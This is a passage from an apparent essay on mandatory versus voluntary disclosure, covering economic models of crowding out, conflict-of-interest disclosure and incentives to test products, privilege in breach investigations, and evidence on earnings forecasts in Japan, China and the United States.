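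This conclusion depends on how much the manager cares about today's price. In the example, he would invest in full, despite having to publish earnings, if the price made up no more than 36% of what he cared about. Changing how firms pay their managers could therefore solve the problem without hiding anything from investors. The model also leaves out the other uses of accounts, such as catching a manager who wastes money.

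### When a required figure replaces a voluntary one

A true and verifiable figure can even reduce what readers know overall. In the earlier example, firm values follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If proving a firm's exact value costs 10 instead of 20, about 87% of firms pay when all disclosure is voluntary, and readers are left with an average squared error of 9.5.

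Now suppose the law requires every firm to publish a noisy figure whose error varies as much as firm value does. This figure alone halves readers' uncertainty, but it also makes silence less damaging to a firm, because readers already have a rough idea of what each silent firm is worth. Only 61% of firms now pay to prove their exact value, and the average squared error in readers' estimates rises to 24. Informativeness falls from 390 to 376, out of a possible 400. To leave readers better informed than before, the required figure would have to remove about 98% of their uncertainty by itself.

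The result changes if proof costs 20, because few firms then report voluntarily and the mandate has fewer reports to displace. The mandate lowers the share of firms that report from 32% to 12%, but informativeness rises slightly, from 268 to 279. In both cases firms spend less on proof, which a legislator might count as a benefit.

Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, find the same pattern in a more realistic market, where investors have done their own research. A mandate can leave the market less informed when disclosure costs are low and the required information is imprecise. The mandate makes the market better informed when disclosure costs are high enough or the required information is precise.

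They also find that public information can lead managers to volunteer more, an effect called *crowding in*. Investors' own research is part of the reason. Suppose their research shows that a silent firm is 20 points better than its public figures suggest. If investors give their research a weight of one half, the share price rises by 10. If the public figures become more reliable, investors may reduce that weight to a quarter. The price then rises by only 5, so the firm gains more than before by proving its value.

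Investors' attitude to risk matters too. If they don't know whether a manager has any information, a silent firm might turn out to be excellent, so betting against it is dangerous. Its shares can then be overpriced. Better public information reduces the overpricing, so a manager gains less from staying silent. Whether public information raises or lowers voluntary disclosure depends on why managers are silent in the first place:

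| Reason for silence | Voluntary disclosure can rise when | Voluntary disclosure can fall when |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is costly | Disclosure is very expensive and investors' own information is precise | More than half of firms disclose, or investors' own information is imprecise |
| The manager may know nothing | Investors' own information is not too precise | Investors' own information is precise |

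In the second case, better public information reliably leaves the market better informed, whether voluntary disclosure rises or falls. It helps most when investors are most unsure whether the manager knows anything. If the public information is favorable and the manager stays silent, his silence suggests that he knows nothing, since a manager with good news would have announced it.

Required disclosure can also encourage voluntary disclosure in other ways. Banerjee and colleagues mention a model by Friedman, Hughes and Michaeli in which a firm benefits only if investors' expectations pass a cut-off, as when a lender approves a loan. A firm whose required figures bring it close to the cut-off may volunteer more to pass it. In Einhorn's 2005 model, required disclosure can increase or reduce voluntary disclosure, depending on how the two kinds of information are correlated.

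A regulator who wants to predict the effect of a mandate therefore has to find out why firms are silent. Sometimes this is easy. A firm that blacks out part of a contract before filing it knows what the contract says, so disclosure must be costly. A drug company that says nothing about a clinical trial may still be waiting for the results, since announcing good results would probably cost it little if a patent protects the drug.

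### What firms do in practice

Redacted contracts can also be used to test whether firms substitute voluntary disclosure for required disclosure. American firms must file their important contracts but can ask to keep sensitive parts confidential. Heinle, Samuels and Taylor (2023), in *Disclosure Substitution*, found that firms that redacted their contracts were more likely to volunteer forecasts. Noh, So and Weber (2019), in *Voluntary and Mandatory Disclosures*, also found that managers treat the two as substitutes, volunteering less when they have more to file.

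The results of both studies fit crowding out better than crowding in, but they leave some doubt about the cause. Firms choose when to redact, and a firm that has just signed a valuable contract has reason to hide the terms from competitors and to tell investors that sales will grow. The studies also count how often managers speak, which is a poor measure of how much readers learn.

One step in the opposite argument, for crowding in, is that investors rely more on public figures when firms must disclose more. The evidence for this step is also indirect. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study by Jayaraman and Wu of an American accounting standard that made firms report more about each line of business. Investors traded less on private information afterwards, which supports this step but doesn't show that firms volunteered more as a result.

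### Making speakers disclose their own interests

Laws often require people who make unverifiable statements to disclose their financial interests too. A broker may have to reveal his commission, and a manager his shareholdings. This should help readers. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, readers who knew what a manager wanted could subtract the right amount from his report to correct for his bias. In the example where half of managers are honest, informativeness would rise from 261 to 417 if investors could tell which managers were honest, because they would believe every honest report and ignore the rest.

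Li and Madarász (2008), in *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts*, show that requiring speakers to disclose their bias can also make advice less informative. They start from Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk but let the reader be unsure of the speaker's bias. Suppose again that a firm is worth anything from 0 to 100 and that its manager can say only "low" or "high". Half of managers want a price 30 points above the true value, and half want one 30 points below.

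If investors don't know which kind of manager they face, the words "high" and "low" are credible. A manager who wants a high price says "high" whenever the firm is worth more than 20, and one who wants a low price says it only when the firm is worth more than 80. Investors price "high" at 66 and "low" at 34, and informativeness is 256. If a law makes each manager reveal which way he leans, informativeness falls to zero, because investors ignore what both kinds say when the known gap is 25 points or more.

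The hidden biases help here because they point in opposite directions and partly cancel out. Opposing biases seem unlikely among most company managers, nearly all of whom want a higher share price. They are more plausible among outside experts, some of whom may have a reason to exaggerate a danger and others to play it down. Disclosure can reduce what readers learn even when the biases are small enough for readers to keep listening. If the managers in the example wanted prices 20 points from the true value instead of 30, their statements would still be credible after disclosure, but informativeness would fall from 441 to 225.

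Li and Madarász assume that everyone reasons correctly, but disclosure can also backfire because people reason badly. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked participants to estimate how much money was in jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view suggested estimates to them. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Only some of the participants whose advisers profited from high estimates were told about this incentive.

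Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their interest was secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it. Participants discounted the advice more after disclosure, by about $6 instead of $3, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average estimate rose from about $17 to $18, while participants with unconflicted advisers estimated about $14. Disclosure therefore benefited the advisers at the participants' expense.

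The researchers suggest that the advisers exaggerated more either because they expected the listener to discount what they said, as managers expect in Kartik's model, or because they felt it was acceptable to exaggerate to a listener who had been warned. Unlike Kartik's readers, listeners in the experiment had only a vague idea of how far to adjust. Knowing how much an interest changes an adviser's advice is much more useful than knowing only that he has one.

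Later experiments gave mixed results. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found the same harmful effect in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), this time with estimates of house prices. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) state their result in their title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. Disclosure can therefore do harm, but it does not always, and harm seems most likely when listeners get no feedback that would teach them how much to discount the advice.

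Advisers in these experiments couldn't get rid of their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have one, and those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. A duty to disclose may therefore work better when the conflict is avoidable, such as a commission that a broker can refuse, than when it comes with the job, such as a manager's wish to keep his firm in business.

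## Whether firms investigate less when they must publish what they find

A firm can avoid having to disclose information by not gathering it. If the law makes a manufacturer publish every safety test, the manufacturer may run fewer tests, and buyers may know less than they would without the law. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reach a version of this result that they call paradoxical, in which a seller will fail to test and disclose only when disclosure is mandatory.

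The result depends on what buyers believe about a product with no published test. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe and worth 100 or dangerous and worth 0. The seller doesn't know which, but he could find out by running a test that costs 10, and he could prove the result. Buyers can't see whether he ran the test.

When disclosure is voluntary, a seller can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. If buyers expect every seller to test, they take silence to mean a failed test and pay nothing. Sellers therefore choose to test, because a seller who tests gets 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 40 after the cost of the test, while one who doesn't test gets 0.

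Under a mandate, a law-abiding seller who is silent can't be hiding a bad result. Buyers conclude he never ran the test and pay 50, the average value. Testing would still bring him only 40, so he doesn't test.

| | Voluntary disclosure | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Price after a good result | 100 | 100 |
| Price after a bad result | 0 | 0 |
| Average income from testing, less the cost | 40 | 40 |
| Price with no published result | 0 | 50 |
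| Does the seller test? | Yes | No |

A seller who tests earns the same under both rules. Under the mandate, however, buyers believe a seller who claims not to have tested, so they pay more for an untested product and the seller stops testing. Informativeness falls from 2,500 to 0.

Matthews and Postlewaite assume that testing is free. In the example, a seller under a mandate would then get 50 on average whether or not he tested, so any testing cost or dislike of risk would stop him from testing.

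If $b$ is the chance of a bad result, $P$ the price of a silent seller's product and $k$ the cost of the test, a seller who may bury bad results tests when

$$(1-b)(100-P) > k.$$

A firm gains from a test only when the result is good, so it won't pay for one it is almost sure to fail. If the chance of a bad result were 95%, the firm would gain at most 5 and wouldn't test under either mandatory or voluntary disclosure.

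Whether a seller tests can also depend on whether buyers expect him to. If a test costs 40 and buyers expect one, he tests, because he would get nothing by staying silent. If they don't expect one, they pay him 50 when he stays silent, and a secret test would bring him only 35 on average after the cost of the test. Pavan and Tirole (2023), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, call this tendency to gather as much information as others expect "expectation conformity". If a test costs less than 25, sellers test whether or not buyers expect it.

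A weakly enforced mandate may not discourage testing at all. Suppose buyers pay 50 when a seller discloses nothing, a test costs 10, and a seller who hides a bad result expects to lose 20 in penalties. He would get 55 on average by testing and hiding any bad result, compared with 50 by staying ignorant. Ignorance becomes the better choice only when the expected penalty exceeds 30.

Enforcing a duty to disclose requires finding out what the firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that the state can sometimes do this, because it can compel testimony under oath, but that a private auditor can't certify that a firm is ignorant. Voluntary disclosure also has a legal requirement. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that a buyer could ask whether the seller had investigated and found bad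 news. If the law made the seller answer truthfully, disclosure would in effect be mandatory, so a right to silence has to include permission to lie in reply to that question.

### When extra tests are worth their cost

More testing isn't always better. In the example so far, buyers purchase every product whether or not it is tested, and the tests change only what they pay. Each seller spends 10 on testing, but sellers as a group gain nothing from it.

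Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, separates mere foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of what people trade. Schweizer (2013), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information as a Hold-up Problem*, describes a case from Cicero that is close to mere foreknowledge. A merchant shipping grain to famine-stricken Rhodes knows that other ships are on their way. His silence keeps the price high for a few days, but his knowledge doesn't bring the island any more grain.

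Knowing about a danger is more useful, because buyers can refuse the product. Suppose a dangerous product harms its owner, so that it is worth −40 instead of 0. An untested product is then worth 30 on average. If the seller tests it and publishes the result, buyers get a product worth 100 half the time and otherwise don't buy it, which averages 50. The test is worth the difference, 20, to society.

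Under a mandate, testing raises the seller's average income by 20, which is also the test's value to society, so he tests exactly when the test is worth its cost. When disclosure is voluntary, he will pay at least 35 for the test, and up to 50 if buyers expect him to run it. He therefore runs a test that costs 30, and society loses 10.

Shavell favours a mandate for sellers because he finds that voluntary disclosure gives them too much reason to investigate, whereas the usual worry about mandates is that they leave too little. He concludes that buyers may need a right to stay silent. If a mining company had to tell a landowner about the ore beneath his field, the price would rise, and the company might not bother to survey the land.

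The argument for sellers assumes that they capture the whole benefit of the test. Schweizer notes that in Shavell's model the informed side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If buyer and seller instead split the gains equally, the seller in the example receives only 10 of the 20 that a test is worth and won't run one that costs 15, so a mandate leads to too little testing.

*Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* (Schweizer, 2017) finds that a mandate gives a stronger incentive to investigate than voluntary disclosure does when the information directly benefits only the other party. Product safety seems to fit, since the danger falls on the buyer.

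His 2013 paper proves a weaker version for cases where nobody would trade without the information. In these cases, a mandate gives firms at least as strong an incentive to investigate as voluntary disclosure does. Suppose a dangerous product is worth −140, so that an untested one is worth −20 on average and buyers refuse it. The seller then gains nothing by staying ignorant or hiding a bad result, so he will pay up to 50 for a test whether or not disclosure is mandatory. A regulator can create the same situation by banning the sale of untested products.

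The same paper gives the opposite ranking when the information concerns how much the investigating party itself would benefit, such as how useful a machine would be in its factory. If nobody would trade without that information, voluntary disclosure gives at least as strong an incentive to investigate as a mandate does, and neither incentive is excessive.

### Bad results that stay hidden

Polinsky and Shavell study firms that each sell a different product and don't know how much harm it will do. Each firm can pay to find out, and the cost varies from firm to firm. As in Dye's model, a firm with bad news can stay silent and pass for an uninformed one.

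They find that more firms test when disclosure is voluntary, but that either rule can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure gives buyers more good results. A mandate gives them the bad results too, and lets them judge untested products correctly because no firm is hiding anything.

The trade-off appears in the earlier example, where a dangerous product is worth −40, if sellers' testing costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100. About 45% of sellers test when disclosure is voluntary, compared with 20% under a mandate. Informativeness is also higher under voluntary disclosure, at about 1,430 instead of 980.

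Yet society does better under the mandate. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers still think a silent seller's product is worth about 10, so they buy it, and every dangerous product sells. The mandate keeps a fifth of the dangerous products off the market. Net of testing costs, the average product is worth 32 to society under the mandate and about 20 under voluntary disclosure. If nobody tested, it would be worth 30.

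Good news matters more to a seller when some people won't buy without it. Suppose each product has two possible buyers, a keen one who would pay 100 if he knew it was harmless and a cautious one who would pay 58. The product is equally likely to be harmless or to cost its owner 40, and a test costs 15. Under a mandate, the seller doesn't test, because testing would raise his average revenue only from 80 to 88. He charges 80 and sells only to the keen buyer.

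When disclosure is voluntary, the seller tests the product. If it is harmless, he proves it and charges 58, and both buyers buy. If it isn't, he stays silent and sells only to the keen buyer, for 60. The average total benefit to the seller and buyers, after the cost of the test, is 94, compared with 80 under the mandate.

Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines whether mandatory or voluntary disclosure is better. Their analysis suggests that a mandate looks best when firms would test anyway and bad results would change what people do, and worst when testing is expensive and the main benefit would be to reassure people who are too cautious.

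### Sellers who already suspect a problem

In these models, a seller who hasn't tested knows no more than his buyers do. Bar-Gill and Porat drop that assumption. In their example, a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years suspects that there is water under the foundations, and she could hire a surveyor to find out.

In the original example with a test cost of 10, suppose that half of sellers know their product has an 80% chance of being safe, and the other half know theirs has a 20% chance. Under a mandate, the confident sellers test because they expect to earn 70 after the cost. Buyers infer that untested products come from worried sellers, so they pay 20 for them. Worried sellers don't test, because they would expect to earn only 10 after the cost. When disclosure is voluntary, all sellers test.

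The mandate therefore stops the tests most likely to reveal a danger. Buyers can partly make up for this by treating a missing test as a warning, so informativeness falls to 1,700 rather than 0. But the owner of a particular house can't tell from a low price whether to repair the foundations.

Bar-Gill and Porat find that voluntary disclosure can be more efficient than a mandate in such cases, though in their basic model the mandate is still better. They also propose a compromise, a duty to disclose only after the sale. The seller has more reason to investigate than under an ordinary mandate, because bad news can't stop the sale. The buyer still learns about the water and can deal with it, whereas under voluntary disclosure the seller would never tell her. This works only if the information is still useful after the sale, so it wouldn't help someone who should never have bought the product.

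### Choosing what to find out

*Welfare Effects of Endogenous Information Acquisition and Disclosure in Duopoly Markets* (2016) models two competing firms that are unsure how strong demand will be. Its main result is that mandatory disclosure can help society if the quality of the firms' information is fixed, but leads firms to gather less precise information if they choose the quality themselves.

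A seller can also choose a test likely to give a convenient answer. In *Covert learning and disclosure*, the seller can learn anything for free and in secret. If he can prove news better than what the reader already believed, he reveals everything he has learned, but he influences the reader by choosing what not to learn.

Suppose half of all products are safe, and a regulator approves a product only if she thinks it is at least 75% likely to be safe. The seller designs a test that every safe product passes, along with a third of the dangerous ones. A product that passes is 75% likely to be safe, so she approves it. She approves two thirds of all products, and a quarter of those are dangerous. A duty to publish wouldn't help her, because the seller hides nothing.

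The regulator does best by accepting only conclusive proof of safety. A pass on the lenient test is then worthless to the seller, so he runs a perfect test, and she approves exactly the safe half. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) reach a related conclusion in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, where tests are costly. Sellers tend to choose simple pass/fail tests, and a planner could inform buyers better and reduce spending on tests by raising the standard for a pass.

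A strict standard is risky because many dangers have no conclusive test. If the seller can't prove anything better than what the regulator already believes, one possible outcome in the model is that he learns nothing and tells her nothing. A regulator who insists on certainty about a rare disaster could therefore stop the seller from testing at all.

### Requiring the test as well as the result

The natural response is to require firms to test as well. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, it should also make them disclose what they find, because firms could not then respond by staying ignorant.

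In practice, the law requires specific tests. Polinsky and Shavell describe American rules that required bicycle manufacturers to test whether the brakes would stop a 150-pound rider, but not whether they would stop a heavier one or how long the brake cables lasted. Mattress manufacturers had to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and they didn't have to measure how toxic the smoke was. An inspector can check that a firm carried out such a test, but the product may have a danger that only a test the regulator didn't think of would reveal.

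A broader duty to search for all serious dangers leaves fewer gaps, but it is much harder to enforce because outsiders cannot verify how thoroughly a firm searched. Suppose the law in the original example requires a test, but a seller can choose between two versions that look the same from outside. The thorough version costs 10 and catches 90% of dangerous products, while the careless one costs 1 and catches 20%.

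If buyers trusted sellers to be thorough, they would pay 91 for a product that passed. A careless seller would then get about 81 on average after costs, compared with 40 for a thorough one. Buyers therefore expect carelessness and pay only 56 for a product that passes. Every seller publishes his result, as the law requires, yet informativeness is 278, compared with 2,045 if all were thorough.

An outside tester can help if the seller doesn't choose or pay the tester. Regulators can also ask for the test plan in advance, inspect the raw records, or put samples with known faults among those to be tested to see whether the firm finds them. These checks work better for a factory test that a firm repeats thousands of times than for an open-ended search for unfamiliar dangers.

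Another option is strict liability, which makes firms pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless. Polinsky and Shavell find that buyers who know they will be fully compensated no longer care about the risk, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. The firm still has a reason to investigate, because it needs to know its costs to set a price. If buyers can reduce the harm by taking care, and can lose their compensation if they don't, the firm even has a reason to publish bad news.

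This solution depends on whether the firm can pay and whether courts can trace the harm to the product. It may also give the firm a new reason not to write down what it finds, because a court can use those records against it.

### What happens after a data breach

Computer security offers some evidence of how firms react to the threat of disclosure. After hackers break into a company's systems, the company often hires outside specialists to work out what happened. Customers whose data the hackers stole may then sue and ask the court for the specialists' report. American law protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients from disclosure (attorney-client privilege), and it also protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Companies therefore have a reason to put their lawyers in charge of the investigation.

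*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examined the effect through more than sixty interviews. The interviewees included companies' security teams, breach lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and insurance brokers (Baker, 2022, *The Cyberlaw Podcast*).

They found that lawyers dominate the response to a breach mainly because companies expect them to keep the findings confidential in any later lawsuit. To protect that confidentiality, lawyers often tell investigators not to write a full report or recommend improvements, and they restrict who inside the company may see the conclusions. The people responsible for preventing future breaches can therefore learn less from what happened.

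Lawyers' fear that firms will have to hand over their forensic reports has some basis. Alston & Bird (2021), a law firm, describes a case in which a court ordered Clark Hill, another law firm, to hand over a report on a security breach, even though Clark Hill's outside lawyers had directed the consultant who wrote it. The court found that Clark Hill would have investigated the breach in the ordinary course of business, and that it had wanted the consultant's security expertise, not legal advice.

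Courts have also considered whether a company already employed the investigators. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) discusses a 2017 ruling against the health insurer Premera. The security company Mandiant was already working for Premera when lawyers took over, and the court noted that Mandiant then changed whom it reported to and how it labelled its messages, but not its task. Debevoise, also a law firm, complains that investigators work faster and more accurately if they already know a company's systems, but hiring them before a breach may make their findings harder to keep out of court.

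The interviews show how people in the industry say they behave, but they don't measure how much less secure companies are as a result. Schwarcz and colleagues did interview people with different interests, including investigators and insurers, who have less reason than lawyers to defend the practice. Their findings also differ from what the simplest models predict. Companies still investigate, since they have to get the hackers out, but they keep a worse record of what they learn.

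Lawsuits also threaten companies more than most disclosure rules do, because the investigators' report may help plaintiffs win damages. A duty to publish the cause of a breach might do less harm if the law barred plaintiffs from using that report as evidence. Companies would still face embarrassment and lost customers, but their lawyers would have less reason to keep the findings from the companies' security staff.

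## What happened when regulators required forecasts and risk statements

Securities regulators in several countries have required firms to publish forecasts or descriptions of risk, so researchers can test some of the predictions about mandatory disclosure. The quality of these statements is much harder to measure than their number, because a forecast can turn out wrong through deceit, overconfidence or bad luck.

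### Japan, where almost every listed firm forecasts

The stock exchange expects a Japanese company to forecast next year's sales, profits and dividend, normally as single numbers, when it publishes its annual results. *Credibility of management earnings forecasts and future returns* (Kitagawa and Shuto, 2015) describes the rules. The first forecast has no legal force and needs no audit, but a firm must by law publish a revision if its estimate of sales changes by 10% or its estimate of earnings by 30%.

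In practice, nearly all firms comply. Kato, Skinner and Kunimura (2009), in *Management Forecasts in Japan*, call the forecasts "effectively mandated", and 94% of the 40,647 yearly observations in their sample from 1997 to 2007 include one. Each year's first forecasts were too high on average, and about 80% of them predicted that earnings would rise. Managers then cut their forecasts during the year, so most firms met or beat their latest forecast. The optimism was greatest at small firms, firms that were performing badly, firms whose insiders owned many of the shares, and firms that had been too optimistic before.

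Kato and colleagues conclude that reputation isn't enough to keep these forecasts accurate. The same firms kept overestimating their annual earnings, even though such forecasts are about the easiest soft information to check. This casts doubt on the argument that managers tell the truth because they will deal with the same investors again.

The average error is fairly small, at 0.8% of the firm's assets in *Managerial discretion over initial earnings forecasts* (Iwasaki, Kitagawa and Shuto 2015, later extended to cover 1997 to 2019). The median is only 0.2%, so a minority of very high forecasts must account for much of the average. In *Optimistic bias in management forecasts by Japanese firms to avoid forecasting losses*, Hah, Kim and Cho (2011) traced 62% of the total optimism to about 5% of firms, which were trying not to forecast a loss.

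Some of this looks deliberate. If managers reported what they expected, about as many firms should forecast a tiny fall in earnings as a tiny rise. Iwasaki and colleagues found unusually few forecasts just below the current year's earnings and unusually many just above. They also predicted each firm's earnings from published accounts and share prices, and treated the difference between the manager's forecast and this prediction as the manager's discretion. Firms that used this discretion to avoid forecasting a fall did worse afterwards, which suggests that they were mostly exaggerating rather than sharing good news that only the manager knew.

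Investors paid attention to the forecasts anyway. Earlier studies cited by Iwasaki and colleagues found that Japanese share prices react more to the forecast of next year's earnings than to the actual earnings published the same day. Kato and colleagues found that how informative a forecast was varied with signs of whether the market found it credible, so investors apparently discounted some forecasts more than others.

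Investors didn't discount optimistic forecasts enough. Kitagawa and Shuto tested a strategy of buying shares in the tenth of firms with the least discretionary optimism in their forecasts and betting against the tenth with the most. The strategy consistently made abnormal profits, so investors had overpaid for shares in firms that exaggerated. Panasonic, one of their examples, forecast a profit of 5 billion yen in May 2012, and its shares rose by 1.4%. In October it forecast a loss of 765 billion yen, and the shares fell by about a fifth. A price reaction alone is therefore a poor measure of a forecast's quality, because prices also react when investors are wrong to believe the forecast.

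*How and Why Do Managers Use Public Forecasts to Guide the Market?* (Charoenwong, Kimura and Kwan, 2020) separates managers who lie from managers who are too hopeful, which the evidence above does not. Japan's finance ministry surveys firms about their expected sales and profits, keeps the answers confidential and can't punish a firm for what it writes. The paper matches these answers to the public forecasts of about 1,800 listed firms a year from 2005 to 2017. The gap between the two forecasts measures reporting bias almost directly.

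Managers' public and confidential forecasts were both too high on average, but the public ones were lower. Managers thus seem to have been sincerely overoptimistic, and to have toned down their optimism in public. A low public forecast is easier to beat, and firms that paid more of their executives' income as bonuses understated more. When firms were short of money and likely to issue shares, their public forecasts were instead more optimistic than their confidential ones. Investors didn't see through the understatement either, since firms that had understated more later earned higher share returns.

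This result is hard to reconcile with the deliberate exaggeration that Iwasaki and colleagues found. The discrepancy may arise partly because an average over 1,800 firms hides the few that refuse to forecast a loss. The confidential figure may also be an internal target rather than what managers expect. According to a research summary from the American Accounting Association, biased forecasts can come from how a firm sets its budgets, not only from an attempt to influence investors.

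Nearly every Japanese firm issues forecasts, so researchers can study forecast quality without having to account for which firms chose to forecast. This also leaves them without a comparable group of Japanese firms that were free not to forecast. Kato's results show that required forecasts can be biased and still move prices, but not whether the same firms' voluntary forecasts would have been better. American forecasts are a weak comparison because lawsuits over false forecasts are much rarer in Japan.

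### China, where only some firms must forecast

China's rules come closer to providing both a group of firms that must forecast and a group that can choose. A listed firm must forecast its annual earnings if it expects them to rise or fall by at least 50%, expects a loss, or expects to return to profit after a loss. *The effects of a mixed approach toward management earnings forecasts* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2018) covers 2004 to 2011, when 81% to 85% of firms with this duty issued a forecast, compared with 18% to 22% of the rest.

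The required forecasts were vaguer than the voluntary ones. About half gave only an upper or lower limit, such as a rise of "at least 50%", while 85% of voluntary forecasts gave a number or a range. The required forecasts also came later. About 15% of voluntary forecasts came at least 200 days before the end of the financial year, while many firms that had to forecast waited until the deadline of 31 January, a month after the year ends. The year's earnings are largely settled by then, so a required forecast is closer to hard information than the word "forecast" suggests.

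Investors still learned from the required forecasts. Share prices moved in the direction of the forecast, more strongly for bad news than for good. The spread of analysts' estimates of a firm's earnings fell by almost half after a required forecast. It fell much less over the same months at firms that had no duty to forecast and issued none.

The duty also seems to produce forecasts when managers are least willing to give them. In the United States, firms are most likely to forecast when their earnings will change little, and tend to stay silent before a large rise or fall. Chinese firms do the opposite because the duty applies to large changes. Even a vague, late forecast of a collapse in profits may be more useful to readers than a precise forecast of an ordinary year.

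The evidence is less clear on whether the mandate lowered quality, as Versano's trade-off between frequency and quality predicts. *Mandatory vs. voluntary disclosure of management forecast in China* (Zhang, Semba and Xu, 2021) found that voluntary forecasts were more accurate than required ones. But firms are required to forecast only when their earnings are unusual, and unusual earnings are harder to predict, so the required forecasts could have been less accurate even if managers had taken equal care over both kinds.

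The figures of Huang and colleagues have a different problem. They could identify the firms that had been required to forecast only from the earnings those firms later reported. They left out 390 cases in which a firm forecast a large change that didn't happen, as well as others in which the forecast pointed to the wrong category. The remaining forecasts are bound to look more accurate than the full set.

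A fairer test would compare firms just on either side of the cut-off, such as those whose profits fell by 49% and by 51%. But Huang and colleagues found that some firms adjusted their accounts to avoid reporting a fall of 50% or more. These firms no longer had to forecast, or could hide that they should have. The adjustments spoil the comparison, and they also mean that the duty to publish soft information made some hard information less reliable.

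Unlike the studies of redacted contracts, the Chinese evidence suggests that required disclosure can encourage voluntary disclosure. Among firms with a small fall in earnings and no duty to forecast, 13% issued a forecast if they had been required to the year before, compared with 4% of those that had neither been required to issue one nor volunteered one. A difference remained after Huang and colleagues matched firms with similar characteristics. They think that managers who have once had to produce a forecast find the next one easier to produce. Zhu, Wang and Wilson (2022) found that Chinese firms also volunteer more forecasts when they expect to have to issue one later.

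A mandate can also remove the information that readers get from a firm's decision to disclose. Barth, Clinch and Ma (2020), in *Information in Mandatory and Voluntary Earnings*, studied firms' forecasts of when they would publish their results. These forecasts are mandatory in China but voluntary in the United States. The Chinese forecasts were informative even when they came from firms that probably wouldn't have volunteered them. But in the United States, investors could also learn from whether and when a firm chose to give a date.

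Penalties in China were light. The authorities could publicly denounce a firm for a missing or inaccurate forecast. However, the database that Huang and colleagues used lists only 51 firms sanctioned over annual forecasts in the whole period, all in cases involving bad news. The median firm's share price fell by 2.5% around the sanction. The Chinese results therefore come from a weakly enforced mandate, and stricter enforcement might have produced better forecasts.

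### The American choice to make mistakes cheaper

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considered requiring earnings forecasts in the 1970s but decided to encourage voluntary ones instead. Managers who published an honest forecast could be sued for fraud if earnings fell short, so the safest choice was to publish nothing.

In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. Shareholders can't win damages over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong. Even without the warnings, they have to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case. It also excludes some statements, including those in a company's first sale of shares to the public.

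The safe harbour was thus a deliberate decision to reduce liability for forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Because courts often can't tell an honest mistake from a lie, a law that protects honest mistakes will also protect some lies. Several courts have held that adequate warnings protect a forecast regardless of what the speaker believed.

In the earlier 100-firm example, with the cost of lying at 40, halving the number of firms that were silent for innocent reasons from sixty to thirty raised informativeness from 300 to 400. If a safe harbour did this but also reduced the cost of lying to 35, nearly all of that gain would be lost, and informativeness would be only about 306. At a cost of 30, it would be about 223.

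Most evidence on the Act's actual effect concerns how often firms issue forecasts. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson reported in 2001 that high-technology firms, which shareholders sued often, issued more forecasts of earnings and sales after the Act. Congress wanted this increase, but technology companies also had more good news to share in those years. Even after the increase, forecasting was not the norm. Huang and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of American firms have issued annual earnings forecasts since 2001.

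### Banning private guidance

Before 2000, many American managers told favoured analysts privately what earnings to expect. Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect on 23 October 2000, banned firms from giving material information to selected analysts or large investors before publishing it. The rule doesn't require firms to forecast, so managers who had guided analysts privately could comply by publishing their guidance or by no longer giving any.

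Researchers can observe the firms that moved to public guidance, but private guidance leaves no public record, so firms that gave it and then stopped giving any guidance are hard to identify. Wang (2007), in *Private earnings guidance and its implications for disclosure regulation*, developed a new measure of private guidance to study why firms had given it and what they did after the ban.

Public guidance became much more common after 2000, but that increase alone can't show whether investors as a whole learned more. If 100 firms had been guiding analysts privately, and 60 of them began publishing their forecasts while the other 40 stopped giving guidance, the number of public forecasts would rise by 60. Ordinary investors would gain information from those 60 firms, but the market would lose whatever the other 40 had been passing on through analysts.

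The form of the forecasts changed too. Iwasaki and colleagues cite two studies which found that American managers gave ranges significantly more often after the rule. Kitagawa and Shuto quote figures showing that ranges made up 45% of forecasts in a sample from 1987 to 1991 and 73% in another from 1997 to 2009. A range can be more honest than a single number if the manager is unsure, so more forecasts with less precision don't necessarily mean that managers traded quality for frequency. Readers also need to know how managers choose their ranges, because actual earnings tend to fall near the top of them.

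The rule's effect is hard to separate from that of the recession that began in the United States in March 2001. *Who is Afraid of Reg FD?*, for example, compares analysts' forecasts for three quarters after the rule with forecasts from several earlier years, but the recession would have made earnings harder to predict even if managers had told analysts as much as before.

The ban didn't end private guidance either. The SEC sued the software company Siebel Systems for breaking the rule, and a federal court dismissed the case in 2005. *Managers’ Private Communications with Analysts* (2025) uses the dismissal to study how managers behave when they have less reason to fear enforcement. It concludes that the threat of enforcement affects how much managers tell analysts in private. Answers from law firm partners suggested that managers worried less about liability after the case. A change in enforcement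 can therefore alter what analysts know even if the text of the rule and the number of public forecasts stay the same.

### Lists of risks in annual reports

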